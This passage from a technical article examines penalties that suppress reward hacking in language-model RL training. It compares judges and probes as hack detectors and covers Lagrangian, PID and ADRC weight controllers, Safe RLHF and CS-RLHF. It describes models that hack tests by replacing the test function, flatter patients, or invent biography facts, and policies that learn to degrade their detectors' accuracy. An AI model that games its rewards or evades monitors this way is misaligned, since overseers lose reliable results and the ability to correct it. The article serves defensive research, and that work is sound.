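| Random errors, 70% accurate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 4.88 |
| Judge: Kimi K2.5 | 0.871 | 0.047 | 0.824 | 2.37 |
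| Judge: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.842 | 0.111 | 0.731 | 2.67 |
| Judge: Qwen3 235B | 0.673 | 0.035 | 0.638 | 3.06 |
| Judge: GLM 5.1 | 0.670 | 0.042 | 0.628 | 3.11 |
| Probe, strict threshold | 0.13 | 0.008 | 0.122 | 16.0 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 0.51 | 0.096 | 0.414 | 4.71 |
| Probe, loose threshold | 0.88 | 0.397 | 0.483 | 4.04 |

A weight of 3 is enough only if d − f is at least 0.65. The standard probe was well below that, and the Qwen3 235B judge was just below it. The formula would therefore predict their failure even if neither had become less accurate during training.

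The formula doesn't account for everything, however. The random detector with 70% accuracy also needed a weight far above 3, yet it did at least as well as the real detectors. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B, the two lowest-ranked judges, have almost the same break-even weight, but the model solved 19.4% of the test exercises after training against GLM 5.1 and 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B.

The table doesn't show how detection rates change during training. A random detector keeps its accuracy throughout, because nothing about a rollout predicts whether the detector will misjudge it. A policy trained against a real detector can learn to produce rollouts that the detector misjudges more often. In the first three runs against the Qwen3 235B judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues had three other judges rate the same runs, and those judges' accuracy fell by 30–34%, although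 the policy had never trained against them. The more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, which would explain GLM 5.1's advantage.

Letting the judge reason before answering gave no consistent benefit. It helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate at the end of training.

A probe can lose accuracy even when the model never starts to hack. In one run with the loose threshold, the probe flagged about 60% of rollouts at the start, though none contained a hack. By the end it flagged almost none. Wong and colleagues then tested it on a separate set of known hacks and found that its recall had dropped from 89% to 48%, a loss that the hacking rate alone would not have revealed.

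The best real detector was the probe trained on hacks from earlier runs in the same environment. It caught 92% of hacks on a test set, and its other scores imply a false-positive rate of about 6%, so its break-even weight is about 2.3. It suppressed hacking in new runs, and suppressed it completely when Wong and colleagues repeated the three runs that had supplied its training data. Building such a probe requires letting a model learn the hack first, and Wong and colleagues doubt that repeating whole runs this way is affordable at production scale.

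### When average error rates mislead

Research on faulty graders supports the distinction between random and systematic errors. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the output, such as its format. According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), systematic errors can slow training, stall it or ruin it, depending on their type. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate.

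Gupta and Joshi report a wide range of outcomes from the controlled arithmetic experiments behind this distinction. When the grader wrongly accepted any answer with a certain property, accuracy could fall from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a different property, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the error occurred only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it because the expected gain was too small.

Random errors are much less harmful, though not for every model. In one study in the review, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

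These studies concern the grader that assigns the reward, not a detector that deducts from it, but both share a weakness because designers usually measure their error rates once, on a fixed set of outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger. That grader also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If a penalty's detector behaves similarly, its false positives will fall mostly on hard prompts, where honest work already receives the least reward.

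An average can hide such a concentration. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested Rad and colleagues' prediction on programming tests that were naturally too lenient. As the theory predicts for a grader better than chance, wrong programs that passed didn't become more common overall. But in a run that looked harmless on average, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable subset of tasks. Similarly, a detector with d − f of 0.8 overall might have a difference near zero on one kind of exercise, and hacking those exercises would still raise expected reward at any practical penalty weight.

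### Weight, threshold and form of the penalty

A designer who suspects the penalty is below break-even can raise the weight or change the detector's threshold. Wong and colleagues tried both, with weights of 1.5, 3 and 6 points.

The lowest weight, 1.5, was almost certainly too low. At a solve rate of 35%, the weight must be at least 1.95 even with a perfect detector. At 1.5, a hack that was always caught would still earn 2 points, compared with 1.55 for an honest attempt. The policy therefore did not need to evade the detector to earn more by hacking, and Wong and colleagues found that low weights did not reduce hacking at all.

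At a weight of 6, d − f only has to exceed 0.325, which it did for the standard probe before training. But a larger weight makes each false positive more harmful. With a weight of λ, a correct program that the detector wrongly flags earns 3.5 − λ, and an incorrect one that it doesn't flag earns 0.5. The two tie at a weight of 3. Above that, the flagged correct program earns less, so the update favours the incorrect one. The break-even formula doesn't account for this because it compares averages.

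The threshold involves a similar choice. A strict threshold flags few honest rollouts but misses most hacks, so the strict probe in the table has a break-even weight of 16, which no designer would want to use. Loosening the threshold lowers the weight to about 4, but the probe then flags 40% of honest programs. Wong and colleagues recommend erring in this direction, accepting many false positives in exchange for high recall. The formula supports their advice whenever loosening the threshold raises d more than f.

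The threshold can also be hard to set accurately. Wong and colleagues chose the probe's three thresholds to give false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on its validation data. On the programming exercises, the actual rates were 0.8%, 9.6% and 39.7%.

They also compared three ways of using the detector's output:

- A **graded penalty** is proportional to the detector's score, so a rollout with a score of 0.2 loses a fifth of the full amount.
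- A **threshold penalty** deducts the full amount from every rollout above a cut-off and nothing from the rest. This is the form that the break-even formula describes.
- **Screening** deducts nothing. It drops flagged rollouts from the comparison, so they neither count towards the group average nor contribute to the reward-based part of the update.

Graded penalties put the most pressure on the policy, because nearly every rollout loses some reward. At a weight of 6, 40% of the runs *degenerated*, meaning that the model stopped writing correct programs and produced outputs that the detector scored low, most often short programs that didn't attempt the exercise. Wong and colleagues found that the average deduction at that weight was close to 3 points from the start. This left a correct program with an average deduction at about 0.5, no more than a failed program with no deduction, so solving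 the exercise brought almost no benefit. Degeneration was rare otherwise, with 12 cases in the paper's 670 training runs.

To compare all these settings on one scale, Wong and colleagues divided the average deduction by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. Settings with a higher ratio tended to have fewer runs that ended in hacking or degeneration (r = −0.65). Hacks had not yet emerged in those steps, so the deductions fell almost entirely on honest rollouts, and the settings that best suppressed hacking also tended to penalize honest rollouts the most early in training.

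The more the penalty dominated the reward, the more the policy also learned to lower the probe's scores, although this relation was weaker (r = −0.24). Designers therefore need a penalty strong enough that the policy doesn't gain from the hack, but not so strong that a low detector score becomes worth more than a correct program.

Screening avoids that pressure because no rollout loses points, and the probe's readings stayed stable under it. But a hack that the detector misses keeps its 3.5 points and a positive advantage, so the update still reinforces it. A threshold penalty can be made large enough for the hacks it catches to outweigh those it misses, whereas screening has no weight to raise and only reduces the number of hacks reinforced. Some probe runs with screening still ended in hacking, and screening brought no benefit with the judge.

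Screening failed in four of ten runs even with perfect labels, because the definition of a hack was too narrow. Wong and colleagues counted a rollout as a hack only if it replaced the test function, passed its own version and failed the real tests. Correct programs that also replaced the function were not counted, so they stayed in the comparison, earned full points and taught the policy to replace the function, a habit that leads to hacks. A broader definition, or a looser detector that also flags attempts, would have removed more of this habit.

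### Easier exercises

The other way to bring a penalty above break-even is to reduce the excess reward that hacks receive. That excess is largest on exercises the model can't solve, so Wong and colleagues replaced some of the hard exercises with easier ones and kept the training set the same size.

Without a detector, all runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest. When hacking occurred on the easiest set, it began about 70 steps later on average, and the models that hacked kept more of their programming ability, solving about 4 percentage points more of the test exercises. Doubling the length of the easy runs to 800 steps made no significant difference, so the easier exercises seem to have prevented some hacking rather than just delayed it.

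The break-even formula explains only part of this result. With no penalty, a hack earns more than the average honest attempt on any exercise that the model doesn't always solve, so the model had an incentive to hack in every run. That incentive is smaller on easier exercises. The first hack in a group gains about 2.4 points over honest attempts at a 20% solve rate and about 1.5 at a 49% solve rate, so each early hack receives less reinforcement on the easier set. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent correct answers stabilise training in this way.

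Whether hacking takes hold also depends on how often the model tries it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on arithmetic puzzles that they could solve honestly or pass by tampering with the files. Only two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 sample solutions, 1.2% of which were hacks. In the reinforcement learning that followed, two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached hacking rates of 80–90%, although the scoring hadn't changed. A break-even weight shows whether training will reinforce or suppress a hack once it appears, but not whether or when the hack will appear.

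### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues used their findings from the programming exercises to improve the detectors in two other environments, again with Qwen3-4B. They lowered the detectors' thresholds and replaced the hardest training prompts with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable judge, and used probes for screening instead of penalties.

In the first environment, the model answered patients' medical questions. Each question ended with the patient's own suggestion, which was right half the time. An answer scored 1 point if it matched a physician's and 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with the patient, so a model that agreed with every patient would average 0.75. The original model matched the physician on only about 25% of the training questions, so flattery scored much higher than its honest answers. Learning to answer correctly would have scored higher still,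 but training led the model towards agreement.

The first version of the probe caught 18% of the hacks and flagged 10% of the honest answers. The difference between these rates was only 0.08, and the probe had no effect on the hacking rate. Lowering the threshold raised the rates to 75% and 48%, so the difference rose to 0.27. With all the improvements, the probe reduced hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a detector, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced hacking by 23.2 points without any loss of accuracy. Both results matched the level of a model trained without the loophole.

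In the second environment, the model wrote one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The score combined the number of factual claims, the share of them that an encyclopaedia article supported, and the quality of the writing. The number of claims counted double, and the model learned to exploit this loophole by filling its biographies with invented dates, places and awards. The table shows the average scores on new prompts, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

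| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights, no loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Double weight on detail, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| First judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| First probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The first judge did nothing to prevent the inventions. Before training, it caught 29% of hacks and flagged 25% of honest biographies, which is barely better than chance, although the test set contained only 93 biographies. The improved judge eliminated the hacking, which fell by 86.2 percentage points. Removing either the lower threshold or the more capable model reversed much of that reduction. Still, training with the improved judge produced less accurate biographies than training with equal weights, so suppressing the hack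 didn't recover everything that a better reward would have taught.

The improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. Lowering its threshold had hardly helped, because this raised recall from 62% to 68% but also raised false positives from 27% to 32%, leaving the gap between them at about 35 points. The easier prompts and the screening made matters slightly worse. The larger problem was that the probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. If its false-positive rate was still 32%, it was flagging fabrications no more often than honest biographies, and a penalty of any size would have failed.

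## Raising and lowering the penalty weight automatically

The best penalty weight may change during training. In the programming exercises, for example, the break-even weight falls as the model learns to solve more of them. The designers would need current figures for the solve rate and both detection rates to recalculate the weight at every step. Instead, they can limit how often the policy may hack and use a rule that adjusts the weight until the policy stays within the limit. This makes the task one of *constrained optimisation*, earning as much reward as possible without exceeding the limit.

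Suppose a policy hacks in a share h of its rollouts and earns an average proxy reward of 1 + 2h − h². The reward rises from 1 when the policy never hacks to 2 when it always does, so training without a penalty drives h to 1. Reward increases with h at the rate 2 − 2h, so the first hacks add the most reward, as they would if the policy hacked first on the exercises it can't solve.

Let the limit be h = 0.1. Assume for now that the detector makes no mistakes and that after each penalty change, the policy trains until it reaches the best h for the new penalty. At the limit, more hacking adds reward at a rate of 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 points per hack, so the right weight is 1.8. The rules below have to find this weight without using the reward formula.

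### The exterior penalty method

The exterior penalty method subtracts c(h − 0.1)² when h is above the limit and nothing otherwise. After each round of training, the designers multiply c by ten and continue training from the current policy. At the best h for a given c, the marginal gain from hacking, 2 − 2h, equals the marginal penalty, 2c(h − 0.1), so h = (1 + 0.1c)/(1 + c).

| c | Hacking rate h | Excess over the limit | Equivalent deduction per hack |
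|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.082 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 0.109 | 0.009 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 0.001 | 1.80 |

The last column is 2c(h − 0.1). The reward of each hacked rollout must fall by this amount for the penalty on h to take effect, because the optimiser works with the rewards of individual rollouts.

The hacking rate approaches the limit of 0.1 but never reaches it. The squared term is flat at the limit, so the deduction there is zero, while hacking still adds 1.8 to the reward. The rate has to stay somewhat above the limit for there to be any deduction.

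Starting with a huge c would shrink the excess but make the penalty very sensitive to noise. With 256 rollouts per training step, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments, the estimate of a hacking rate of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.019. An error of that size changes the deduction by about 0.4 points at c = 10 and by almost 4 points at c = 100, which is twice the deduction needed.

### Lagrange multipliers

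The second rule remembers earlier rounds by storing a weight, the *Lagrange multiplier* λ. The policy maximises

1 + 2h − h² − λ(h − 0.1),

and after each round the rule changes the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(h − 0.1)).

Here η is a step size that the designers choose. The weight goes up when the policy hacks more than the limit allows and down when it hacks less. This procedure is called *dual ascent*. In training, it means subtracting λ from the reward of every hacked rollout. The remaining 0.1λ is the same for all rollouts, so it cancels when the optimiser compares them.

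For a given weight λ, the best hacking rate is 1 − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The table starts from λ = 0 and compares two step sizes.

| Round | λ (η = 1) | h (η = 1) | λ (η = 4) | h (η = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.33 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 0.21 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 0.16 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.74 | 0.13 | 2.0 | 0 |
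| 7 | 1.77 | 0.11 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.79 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 0 |

With η = 1, each round halves the distance between λ and 1.8, and the hacking rate settles at the limit of 0.1. With η = 4, λ overshoots to 3.6 and then falls by only 0.4 a round, because a policy that never hacks is 0.1 below the limit. From round 6 onwards, λ alternates between 2.0 and 1.6, and the hacking rate alternates between 0 and 0.2.

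Those two rates average 0.1, so the policy meets the limit on average. But developers release one model, usually the last, and here the last model either never hacks or hacks twice as often as the limit allows. The weight is also needlessly high during the long stretch without hacking, so with a real detector, every honest rollout flagged by mistake loses more reward than necessary.

Whether a step size is too large depends on how strongly the policy responds to the penalty weight. In this example, the weight eventually settles for any η below 4, and with η = 2 it reaches 1.8 after one round. The designers of a real training run don't know the corresponding numbers.

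The example also settles easily because its reward curve is curved rather than straight. If every hack gained the same 2 points, the reward would be 1 + 2h, and the policy would always hack when λ was below 2 and never hack when λ was above 2. No step size could then hold the rate at 0.1. Fixing λ at 2 would not help either, because every hacking rate would earn the same penalised reward.

### The augmented Lagrangian

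In 1969, Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell proposed combining the two rules. The *augmented Lagrangian* subtracts both λ(h − 0.1) and c(h − 0.1)², and after each round adds 2c(h − 0.1) to λ. This shifts the squared term's deduction to the multiplier, so the next round can maintain the same deduction with less excess hacking.

With c fixed at 10, the hacking rate falls from 0.182 to 0.107, 0.101 and then 0.100 as the multiplier rises from 0 to 1.64, 1.79 and then 1.80. The exterior penalty method needed a c of 1,000 to get the rate as low as 0.101.

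The squared term also reduces oscillation, because it makes the policy respond less sharply to λ. The run with η = 4 cycled indefinitely, but adding the squared term with c = 1 brings λ to 1.8 after one round.

### Treating the weight as a controller

Control engineers face a similar problem when they adjust a heater to keep a room at a set temperature. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to explain why multipliers oscillate. Dual ascent adds up all past violations of the limit, which engineers call *integral* control. The sum reacts slowly when hacking begins and stays high after it stops.

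The exterior penalty is *proportional* control, because its deduction depends only on the present violation. The augmented Lagrangian uses both. A *PID* controller adds a third, *derivative* term, which responds to how fast the violation is changing. Writing gₜ for the hacking rate at step t minus the limit, the weight is

λₜ = max(0, K_p·gₜ + K_i·(g₁ + … + gₜ) + K_d·(gₜ − gₜ₋₁)).

The designers choose the three gains, K_p, K_i and K_d. Suppose the gains are 2, 1 and 1, and that hacking exceeds the limit by 0, 0.1, 0.3 and then 0.1. At the third step, the integral term alone would give a weight of 0.4, whereas the full formula gives 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2. At the fourth step, hacking has fallen, but the integral term alone rises to 0.5, while the full formula drops to 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.5. The PID weight therefore rises and falls with hacking sooner than the integral term alone does.

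Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel brought PID control to reinforcement learning in 2020. Zhang and colleagues agree that it reduces oscillation but object that it is sensitive to its gains, and that gains which work on one task often fail on another.

A large λ causes trouble of its own, because it makes the policy's updates larger. The usual remedy, which Zhang and colleagues also adopt, is to divide the whole objective by 1 + λ:

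(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ).

After dividing by 1 + λ, the reward and the cost each have a weight of one half at λ = 1, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 at λ = 9. The division keeps their ratio the same but stops the total weight from growing with λ. It would make almost no difference for the original version of GRPO, because GRPO already divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group.

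Zhang and colleagues' own controller adapts a method from 1998 called *active disturbance rejection control* (ADRC). It changes two things. First, it tightens the limit gradually instead of enforcing it from the start. If the policy's initial cost is x₀, the cost is steady and the final limit is d, the target at time t is

d + (x₀ − d)(1 + kt)e^(−kt),

where k sets the speed. In the hacking example, with x₀ = 1, d = 0.1 and k = 0.1, the target would be 0.76 after 10 steps, 0.47 after 20 and 0.14 after 50. The weight then never has to respond to a violation of 0.9 all at once, which is what sent it to 3.6 in the table above.

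The second change is an *observer*, a running estimate of everything other than the weight that affects the cost, such as noise and the policy's continuing changes. The controller uses this estimate to make corrections immediately instead of waiting for violations to accumulate. Zhang and colleagues show that PID and plain dual ascent are special cases of their formula, and they derive a minimum setting for the observer that the program can estimate from observed costs.

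They tested the three controllers on simulated robots and vehicles. This table gives the percentage of training during which a simulated racing car exceeded its safety limit, for each of four reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | Dual ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| TRPO | 64.3% | 49.3% | 34.0% |
| DDPG | 71.4% | 72.1% | 68.4% |
| TD3 | 75.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% |

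ADRC made a large difference with PPO and TRPO, which learn from the current policy's own behaviour, but very little difference with DDPG and TD3, which also reuse older data. On a second task, in which a car pushes an object, ADRC had the lowest violation rate with all four algorithms. The reductions reported in the abstract, 74% in violations and 89% in their size, are best cases. Results also varied a lot between runs, with reported standard deviations of about 20 percentage points for PPO.

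Much of the method's benefit seems to come from the gradual limit. In a separate PPO experiment with the racing car, the full method exceeded the limit 33% of the time, compared with 65% without the gradual limit and 79% for PID.

In the same racing task, Zhang and colleagues' method did better than PID at every setting they report, but changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%. The method is therefore less robust to its settings than they claim, and designers would still have to choose them carefully.

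Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, address the same delay with a squared term, much like an augmented Lagrangian. Their effective weight is

λ + α·w·max(0, g),

where g is the current violation, α is a constant between 0 and 1, and w is roughly 1 divided by the squared steepness of the constraint. Steepness means how quickly the violation changes as the policy's parameters change. Where the constraint is flat, a small update barely reduces the violation, so the rule pushes harder. Where it is steep, a hard push would overshoot, so the rule pushes more gently.

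If g is 0.2 and α is 0.5, the extra weight is 0.4 at a steepness of 0.5 and 0.025 at a steepness of 2. The extra term disappears once the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change the solutions of the original problem. Belouadah and colleagues report faster recovery from violations on simulated navigation and movement tasks. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested their rules on language models.

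### From robots to language models

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which uses human preferences as its reward, already included an adjustable weight of this kind. Developers commonly penalise distance from the initial model and adjust the penalty's weight to keep that distance near a target. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) observe that such a weight is in effect a Lagrange multiplier, and they apply multipliers to the proxy rewards themselves.

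The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One proxy measured how closely the line matched the wording of a reference reply. The other measured whether it had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. To represent the intended goal, they used an evaluation score that averaged several other measures of text quality and variety, in place of human ratings. When they trained on either proxy alone, the evaluation score first rose with the proxy score and then fell. They call the proxy score at which the evaluation score peaks the *proxy point*.

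The proxy points, beyond which a higher score is no longer meaningful, served as the limits. In the most successful version, the policy stays as close as it can to the initial model while keeping each proxy score at its proxy point. Each proxy has its own multiplier, which can be positive or negative, so the proxy counts as a reward while its score is too low and can become a penalty once the score is too high.

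This version and one that only required each score to *reach* its proxy point did better on the evaluation than training with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues had chosen the fixed weights from ten preliminary runs, the same number they allowed for finding the proxy points. The constrained version also held up better when they trained three times as long. A version that maximised both proxies while keeping them below their proxy points did less well, probably because its training was less stable.

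Noise made the penalty weights erratic, so Moskovitz and colleagues kept them within a fixed range. They also used little or no momentum, a technique that carries part of each update into the next, because more momentum could keep the weights high long after the policy had met its limits.

The limits had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the evaluation score rise quickly but level off early, and setting them 10% too high let the policy over-optimise the proxies again. The two proxies also influenced each other, so the best pair of limits differed from the pair estimated from separate runs. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore developed a search that adjusted the limits within one longer run, using occasional evaluations. The search found good limits, but they caution that the workable range was small, so it may have started near a good pair by luck.

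This approach sets the limit by measurement rather than guesswork, but someone must be able to measure the intended goal during training. It also treats a proxy as reliable up to a certain average score, and a limit on the average can't separate responses the proxy judges well from those it judges badly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises the approach for keeping the policy close to the initial model whether or not the reward model is reliable further away. In the paper's experiments, the reward model picked the better of two responses 75.9% of the time when the responses resembled its training data, but only 58.1% of the time when they didn't.

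### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the same month as Moskovitz and colleagues' paper, used a multiplier to balance helpfulness against harm. Human annotators ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and for harm. They also labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm, whose score should be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

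Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible response, so Dai, Pan and colleagues limited the average instead:

average cost + d ≤ 0.

The designers choose d, and a larger value requires a lower average cost. Suppose the cost model scores nine responses at −1 each and one at +5. The average is −0.4, so the policy meets the limit if d = 0, despite the one seriously harmful response, but not if d = 0.5. The designers therefore control the rate of harm only indirectly, by setting a number on the cost model's scale.

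Training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, so the weight on harm adjusts to the model's behaviour. Dai, Pan and colleagues ran this process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round they collected new human judgements and trained new reward and cost models, so the cost model changed between rounds while λ adapted within each one. From the second round they also searched for prompts that drew harmful answers. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original, and the adaptive weight handled the conflict between the two aims better than a fixed one. IR³ later used the same kind of multiplier to limit the hacking part of its reconstructed reward.

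### The case for a fixed weight

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, reject both the multiplier and the cost model of Safe RLHF. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

average reward − λ·max(0, average cost − d),

where λ stays fixed. The penalty is *rectified*, meaning that it applies only above the limit.

On the hacking example, a rectified penalty with a weight of 1 leaves the hacking rate at 0.5. With any weight of 1.8 or more, the best rate is exactly 0.1, so the designers can choose a large weight without calculating the minimum exactly. The squared penalty never brings the rate down to the limit because it is flat there, but the rectified penalty has a corner at the limit, and its full slope applies as soon as the policy crosses it.

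Pandit and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient weight. If no reward exceeds R_max, the average cost of the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε provided that

λ ≥ R_max / ε.

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, breaking the limit can gain at most R_max. The penalty subtracts λ times the violation, so any violation larger than R_max/λ results in a net loss. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the possible gain rises to 2R_max, and the weight must double to keep the same bound on violations.

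The bound is very conservative. For the hacking example, with R_max = 2 and ε = 0.01, it requires a weight of 200, although 1.8 is enough. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight that they don't derive from R_max, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the models they train. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which training may not find.

Their main objection to multipliers is that the usual guarantee covers only an average over the course of training, as in the run with η = 4. Averaging a large language model's parameters over all those steps can't be expected to produce a good model. They also want a model that withstands prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and average safety isn't enough for that. Their own method shares this second weakness, since its limit also applies to the average cost. They acknowledge this and explain that a limit on each response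 would make training brittle.

The methods also differ less than the word "fixed" suggests, because the deduction still responds to the policy. A harmful response loses reward in proportion to λ only while the average is above the limit. Because training takes steps of finite size, the policy can keep crossing the limit in both directions, and a larger weight makes the steps back larger. A large weight is therefore safe in theory but can still make training unstable.

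Pandit and colleagues' criticism of Safe RLHF's cost model may matter more. The model learns partly from rankings, which have to place one response higher even when both are harmless. Five responses yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels and push a harmless response above zero, which counts as unsafe. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model rated that reply 0.80.

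CS-RLHF trains a classifier only on safe and unsafe labels, without rankings, and this classifier rated the same reply 0.05. It agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. Its training labels mark any content that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's intention, so they reflect a policy decision as well as a measurement. Human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF's responses in about 60% of comparisons. The systems compared had different cost models as well as different penalties, so this figure doesn't show how much the fixed weight contributed.

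### A guarantee for the last model

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, answer the objection about averages by changing how the multiplier and the policy are updated. They first explain the oscillation with a simple problem in which each side's objective is linear, as in the case where every hack gains 2 points. The solution in that case is a hacking rate of 0.1 and a weight of 2.

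Earlier, the policy trained to its best response after every change of weight. That takes a lot of compute for a language model, so methods like Safe RLHF take only a few policy steps after each change. Suppose the hacking rate starts at 0.2 and the weight at 2, and both move gradually with a step size of 0.5. Hacking is above the limit, so the weight rises, which then lowers the hacking rate. By the time hacking reaches the limit, the weight is too high, so hacking keeps falling. After four steps, the rate is 0.056 and the weight is 2.15, further from the solution than at the start. A smaller step size slows this outward spiral but doesn't stop it.

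The *optimistic* method first uses the latest information about the policy and the weight to predict where each is heading. It then goes back and makes the actual update using the predicted values. In a simplified version of the same example, four such steps bring the hacking rate to 0.05 and the weight to 2.025. The combined distance from the solution shrinks from 0.1 to 0.056, whereas ordinary steps increased it to 0.156. The policy starts to correct before the weight has overshot because it responds to the weight that is about to apply.

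Li and colleagues prove that with this method the last policy, and not only the average, converges to the best one that meets the limits. The proof needs three assumptions:

- some policy meets every limit with room to spare;
- all rewards and costs are bounded;
- the initial model gives every possible response some probability.

This result applies when training can adjust the probability of each response freely. A real language model's parameters each affect many responses, and for such a model the proof guarantees only that the last policy is close to the best one. The gap between them depends on errors in the estimates and on what the parameters can express.

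The result weakens the argument for a fixed weight but does not answer the other criticisms. The limits still apply to averages, so a single response can be harmful. Li and colleagues also assume cost signals that come from human rankings, the kind that Pandit and colleagues found unreliable. If the cost model overrates harmless answers, a better algorithm will converge more reliably to the wrong balance. The designers also still set the limits.

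### Limits on what a detector flags

All these rules act on measured costs. In the hacking example, the rule would see the share of rollouts that a detector flags, which is

f + (d − f)h,

where d is now the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate. If those rates stay constant, the multiplier has a real advantage over a calculated weight. A weak detector reduces the average loss from hacking, so hacking persists and λ rises until the penalty is large enough. The designers don't need to know the break-even weight or the size of the detector's errors to get this compensation.

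They do need to know the errors to set the limit. The next table shows a 10% limit on flagged rollouts applied to detectors from Wong and colleagues' experiments, using the rates measured before training.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Actual hacking rate at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Kimi K2.5 | 0.871 | 0.047 | 6% |
| Judge: Qwen3 235B | 0.673 | 0.035 | 10% |
| Probe, strict threshold | 0.13 | 0.008 | 75% |
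| Probe, standard threshold | 0.51 | 0.096 | 1% |
| Probe, loose threshold | 0.88 | 0.397 | none possible |

With the strict probe, three quarters of the rollouts could contain hacks before the weight began to rise. The loose probe flags almost 40% of honest rollouts, so even a policy that never hacks is far above the limit. The weight would then keep rising until the policy produced honest programs that the probe no longer flagged, or learned to evade the probe in some other way. Li and colleagues' first assumption fails in this case unless the policy can make such a change, and if it can, the rule rewards the change.

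The designers can correct for known error rates. To allow 10% hacking, they would set the limit on flagged rollouts at f + 0.1(d − f), which is about 2% for the strict probe and 45% for the loose one. But these rates change as the policy trains. If the Qwen3 235B judge lost half its recall and its false-positive rate stayed the same, the policy could hack in 22% of its rollouts without exceeding a 10% limit.

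A falling flag rate also lowers λ, whatever the cause. In the run where Wong and colleagues' loose probe gradually stopped flagging rollouts, the model never hacked. An automatic rule would have raised λ sharply and then reduced it to zero, just when the probe had lost much of its ability to detect hacks. To find out whether the model was behaving better or the detector had weakened, the designers would have to label a sample of recent rollouts independently and recalculate the limit from the new error rates.

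## Adding and removing penalties during training

A rule that adjusts the weight can act only on features already on the list. Dynalize, which Baldo and colleagues developed at Sword Health, changes the list and keeps the weight at 0.5. The policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, trains on 512 rollouts per step (16 answers to each of 32 prompts). GLM 5.2, a large language model, writes the penalties, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is about the same size as the policy, is the judge.

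### One cycle

1. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 receives 32 rollouts from the previous step, two answers to each of 16 prompts. It also receives their scores, the sign of each advantage and the current list of penalties. The sign comes from the reward model's score alone, so the search looks for whatever the reward model favours, even if a penalty already outweighs it.
2. GLM 5.2 looks for flaws in the rollouts with a positive advantage. It describes each one in a sentence or two that a judge can apply to a single reply, and cites the rollouts that show it. Its instructions prefer an empty list to a penalty on genuine quality. A flaw must appear in answers to at least two prompts.
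3. A second pass compares the candidates with the current list and discards any that reword, narrow or widen an existing penalty. At most one new penalty joins the list.
4. The judge checks every rollout against the whole list in a single pass, and each match costs 0.5 points.
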